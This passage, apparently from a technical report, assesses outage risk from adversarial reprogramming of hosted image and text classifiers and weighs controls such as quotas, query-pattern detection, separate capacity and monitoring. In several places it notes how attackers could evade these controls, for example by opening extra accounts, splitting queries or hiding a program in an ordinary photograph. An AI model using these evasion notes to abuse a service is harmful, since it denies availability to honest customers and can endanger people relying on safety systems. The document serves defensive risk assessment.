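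|---|---|---|---|
| Shared capacity | 2% | 2 hours | 0.7 minutes |
| Operator's decision | 5% | 6 hours | 5.4 minutes |

The attack's expected outage totals about six minutes a year. A provider that promises 99.9 percent availability can be down for 8.8 hours a year, so this attack would use about 1 percent of that. Most of the expected outage comes from the operator's response to the attack. Without the limit on each account, an overload might be ten times as likely, which would raise the total to about 13 minutes.

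These figures are no more reliable than the three guesses behind them, and nobody has the incident data to replace those guesses. The figures are still useful for comparison. If the chance of repurposing were 100 percent instead of 30, the expected loss would be about 20 minutes, so even a large error in that guess wouldn't make the attack one of the provider's main causes of outage.

### If someone's safety depends on the labels

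The same service could get a very different rating if a customer used it to protect people. In one invented example, a quarry sends the service a picture every second from a camera above a rock crusher. The service returns a label showing whether a person is in view, and the crusher stops if the label takes more than half a second to arrive.

In the simple queue model, the share of requests that take longer than $t$ seconds is

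$$e^{-(\mu - \lambda)t},$$

where $\mu$ is the capacity and $\lambda$ the total arrival rate. The table shows how often an answer for the crusher would be late.

| Hostile requests per second | Late answers | Average time between late answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00003% | 38 days |
| 5 | 0.0004% | 3 days |
| 10 | 0.005% | 6 hours |
| 20 | 0.7% | 2.5 minutes |
| 25 | 8.2% | 12 seconds |

Two accounts that each stay within the limit of five requests a second could stop the crusher about four times a day, though in practice the late answers would come in clusters. The attack would hardly affect the photo archive, where the average response would take 50 milliseconds instead of 33. The attacker needn't know that the quarry exists, and a new honest customer with the same traffic would do the same damage.

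An assessor should therefore rate loss of service as likely for the quarry, although the model and the attacker are unchanged. The impact is also high, because a crusher that stops whenever an answer is late protects people but halts production, and one that keeps running without an answer could kill somebody. These two outcomes should be rated separately, since the reactor assessments showed that a safe shutdown can make an attack look less serious for availability than it is.

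Withdrawal would also take longer to reverse at the quarry. The photo archive could resume using the service as soon as the operator closed the offending account, but the quarry might have to repeat its safety checks first. A public service with no guaranteed response time is a poor choice for this job. If the quarry ran a model on its own computer and used a separate sensor to detect anyone entering the area, it would no longer depend on strangers' traffic.

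### What a control may cost honest users

Controls can also deny people service by wrongly refusing their requests. At 70 requests a second, six minutes of outage a year loses about 26,000 of the year's 2.2 billion requests. A new control that removed the whole risk would still leave honest users worse off if it wrongly refused more than about one request in 86,000. This comparison counts only availability. A provider might accept more refusals to prevent theft or harmful use of its model, and a refusal does less harm to a user who can try again.

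The main controls apply to different routes, and the evidence for them varies.

| Control | Route it can block | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and closing accounts | Shared capacity, operator's decision | Incidents with chatbots |
| Quotas and minimum delays | Shared capacity | Simulated overload attack |
| Input-format checks | Few strict attacks | Reasoning from how programs work |
| Detection of related queries | Shared capacity, operator's decision | Reasoning from published query patterns |
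| Separate capacity | Shared capacity | Queue calculations |
| Output monitoring | Stored state, operator's decision | Reasoning from fixed weights |
| Fallback and fast recovery | All five | Simulated overload attack, calculations |

### Accounts and quotas

Marshall and colleagues recommend countering reprogramming with strong authentication between client and server, access control and closing the offending accounts. These measures can protect the service for other users. Chipotle, for instance, blocked the software that was using its chatbot for programming and apparently didn't have to take the chatbot offline.

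Authentication confirms which account sent a query, but it doesn't reveal the query's purpose. The researchers who reprogrammed Clarifai's filters in 2020 were paying customers, and a thief with a stolen key also passes the check. An attacker whose account is closed can open another. If a website sends all its visitors' pictures through one account, closing that account to stop one visitor's attack also cuts off the other visitors.

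Staff would also have to act quickly. The largest Clarifai run used 26,400 queries, which would take 88 minutes at five requests a second. An operator who reviewed suspicious accounts once a day would probably find the program already finished.

Marshall and colleagues suggest a minimum time between calls as a defence against evasion, because attackers often need many attempts. A one-second gap would stretch the Clarifai run to 7.3 hours, which a patient attacker could easily accept. An honest customer uploading 50,000 camera-trap pictures for a wildlife survey would need almost 14 hours, longer than the attacker. The rule also would not slow someone who built the program on a downloaded copy of the same model.

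A total limit for a whole group of users is harder to evade by opening more accounts, but it also restricts honest users. The cap that researchers tested against GateDrain kept delays short but turned away more than half of the legitimate cloud requests from users who had not logged in. The provider can reduce this harm by applying the limit only when the server is busy and by dividing the available capacity among accounts, although an attacker with many accounts would still get many shares.

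### Checking the queries

Marshall and colleagues advise developers to define a well-formed input and reject everything else. This could stop damaged files, oversized pictures and text sent to the wrong field. An adversarial program would normally pass, because its designers kept every value within the valid range for a picture. A stricter rule against strange-looking pictures might catch crude programs, but it would also refuse infrared photographs or pictures from a broken camera. An attacker can also evade such a rule by hiding a program in an ordinary photograph.

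Another control is feature squeezing, in which a detector compares the model's outputs for the original input and a simplified version. A large difference suggests an attack. Feature squeezing was designed for evasion attacks, where small changes to an input often have a large effect. Adversarial programs can be large and conspicuous, so they might survive the simplification. A provider shouldn't rely on feature squeezing without testing it on such programs.

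A service can also return less information. Marshall and colleagues recommend rounding confidence scores to make models harder to steal. Rounding should also interfere with building an image program through queries, because the method used on Clarifai depends on tiny changes in the scores. If a score moves from 2.3 to 2.4 percent and the service returns "2 percent" both times, the attacker learns nothing from that query. Larger alterations to the image might still change the rounded score, and customers who rank their pictures by confidence would lose some precision.

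Returning only labels is a stricter control, but it doesn't eliminate the risk. When a service returns only labels, Shapira and colleagues give a score of zero to any attack that needs confidence values. Giving every reprogramming attack that score would understate the risk, because Neekhara and colleagues reprogrammed text classifiers using labels alone.

Looking for related queries is more promising while an attacker is still building a program. Ordinary customers rarely send the same picture 11 times with tiny alterations, as Tsai and colleagues did in their best run on Microsoft's service. Queries that use the finished program also resemble each other, because in the 2018 layout about 99 percent of the values in every query come from a pattern that never changes.

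But the wildlife survey would look suspicious too, because a camera fixed to a tree produces thousands of pictures with an identical background and a small animal in the middle. A detector could compare how pictures differ, or the operator could exempt known customers, though an attacker might then imitate a fixed camera. Attackers can also split their queries among several accounts, switch between programs or spread the task's data across the whole picture.

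Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms, because hostile queries are rare. A detector that catches 99 percent of hostile queries and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of honest ones would raise about 7,000 alarms on a day with six million honest requests and 1,000 hostile ones. About 14 percent of those alarms would be correct. A customer who sends 1,000 honest pictures has a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Closing an account after a single alarm would be unreasonable. Slowing the account down while a person reviews it would do less harm if the detector is wrong.

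### Separate capacity

A provider can protect important customers by giving them their own servers. The attacker's queries then don't affect those customers' queue, however many accounts the attacker opens. This also protects them from ordinary surges in demand, and the provider doesn't have to recognise hostile queries.

The disadvantage is that separate servers can't share requests. If the photo-labelling service splits its capacity of 100 requests a second into two equal halves that each receive 35 requests a second, the average response time doubles from 33 to 67 milliseconds in the simple queue model. To get back to 33 milliseconds, each half needs a capacity of 65 requests a second, or 130 in total. The provider would pay for 30 percent more capacity every day to limit the effects of a rare attack.

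Separation can also be incomplete. Both halves might rely on the same login system, database or screening model, and an overload there would affect everyone. Separation does not help if the operator loses confidence in the model and withdraws it from both halves.

### Monitoring, fallback and recovery

An operator who discovers hostile queries needs to know whether the model still works for other customers. The operator can test this by sending the model a set of pictures with known labels every few minutes. If a fault makes the model mislabel 5 percent of pictures at random, a set of 100 has a 99.4 percent chance of revealing it. The test could miss a change that affects only a few inputs, so the operator should also check that the stored weights are unchanged.

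Strict reprogramming would pass both tests, so they can't detect it, but they can help the operator avoid an unnecessary shutdown. If the labels and weights are unchanged, the operator has good evidence that other customers can keep using the service while staff deal with the suspicious account.

The operator could look for the attacker by monitoring the labels each account receives. An account that gets only ten animal names, each about equally often, might be using the classifier to read digits, but a small zoo's legitimate use might produce a similar pattern. The attacker could also hide the pattern by assigning many labels to each answer, as Neekhara and colleagues did with images. The monitor should therefore alert a person about the individual account rather than suspend the whole service.

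Systems that learn or store text during use need different precautions. McGraw and colleagues suggest resetting them periodically to a known state. A nightly reset would remove hostile text within 24 hours, but it would also erase anything useful learned from honest users that day. Saving the system's state before each update allows a more selective repair if the operator can tell when the hostile text arrived.

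A fallback, such as the small local model in the GateDrain tests, can keep some service running through an overload or a withdrawal. It should share as few parts as possible with the main system and be tested under full load. If all 70 requests a second suddenly move to a fallback that can process only 50, it will fail too.

Recovery time often matters as much as the number of outages. If a service runs for an average of 1,000 hours between failures and takes six hours to recover, it is available 99.4 percent of the time. Cutting recovery to one hour raises this to 99.9 percent. Marshall and colleagues advise providers to set an acceptable time for fixing a reported problem, which gives staff a target they can practise meeting.

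Users may keep waiting after the repair. If the photo-labelling service stops for an hour and its customers hold on to their requests, about 252,000 will be waiting when it returns. With spare capacity of 30 requests a second, the service will need another two hours and 20 minutes to clear the backlog. Answering the newest requests first would help the quarry, which can't use hour-old pictures of its crusher, and the wildlife survey could wait until night for its older photos to be labelled.
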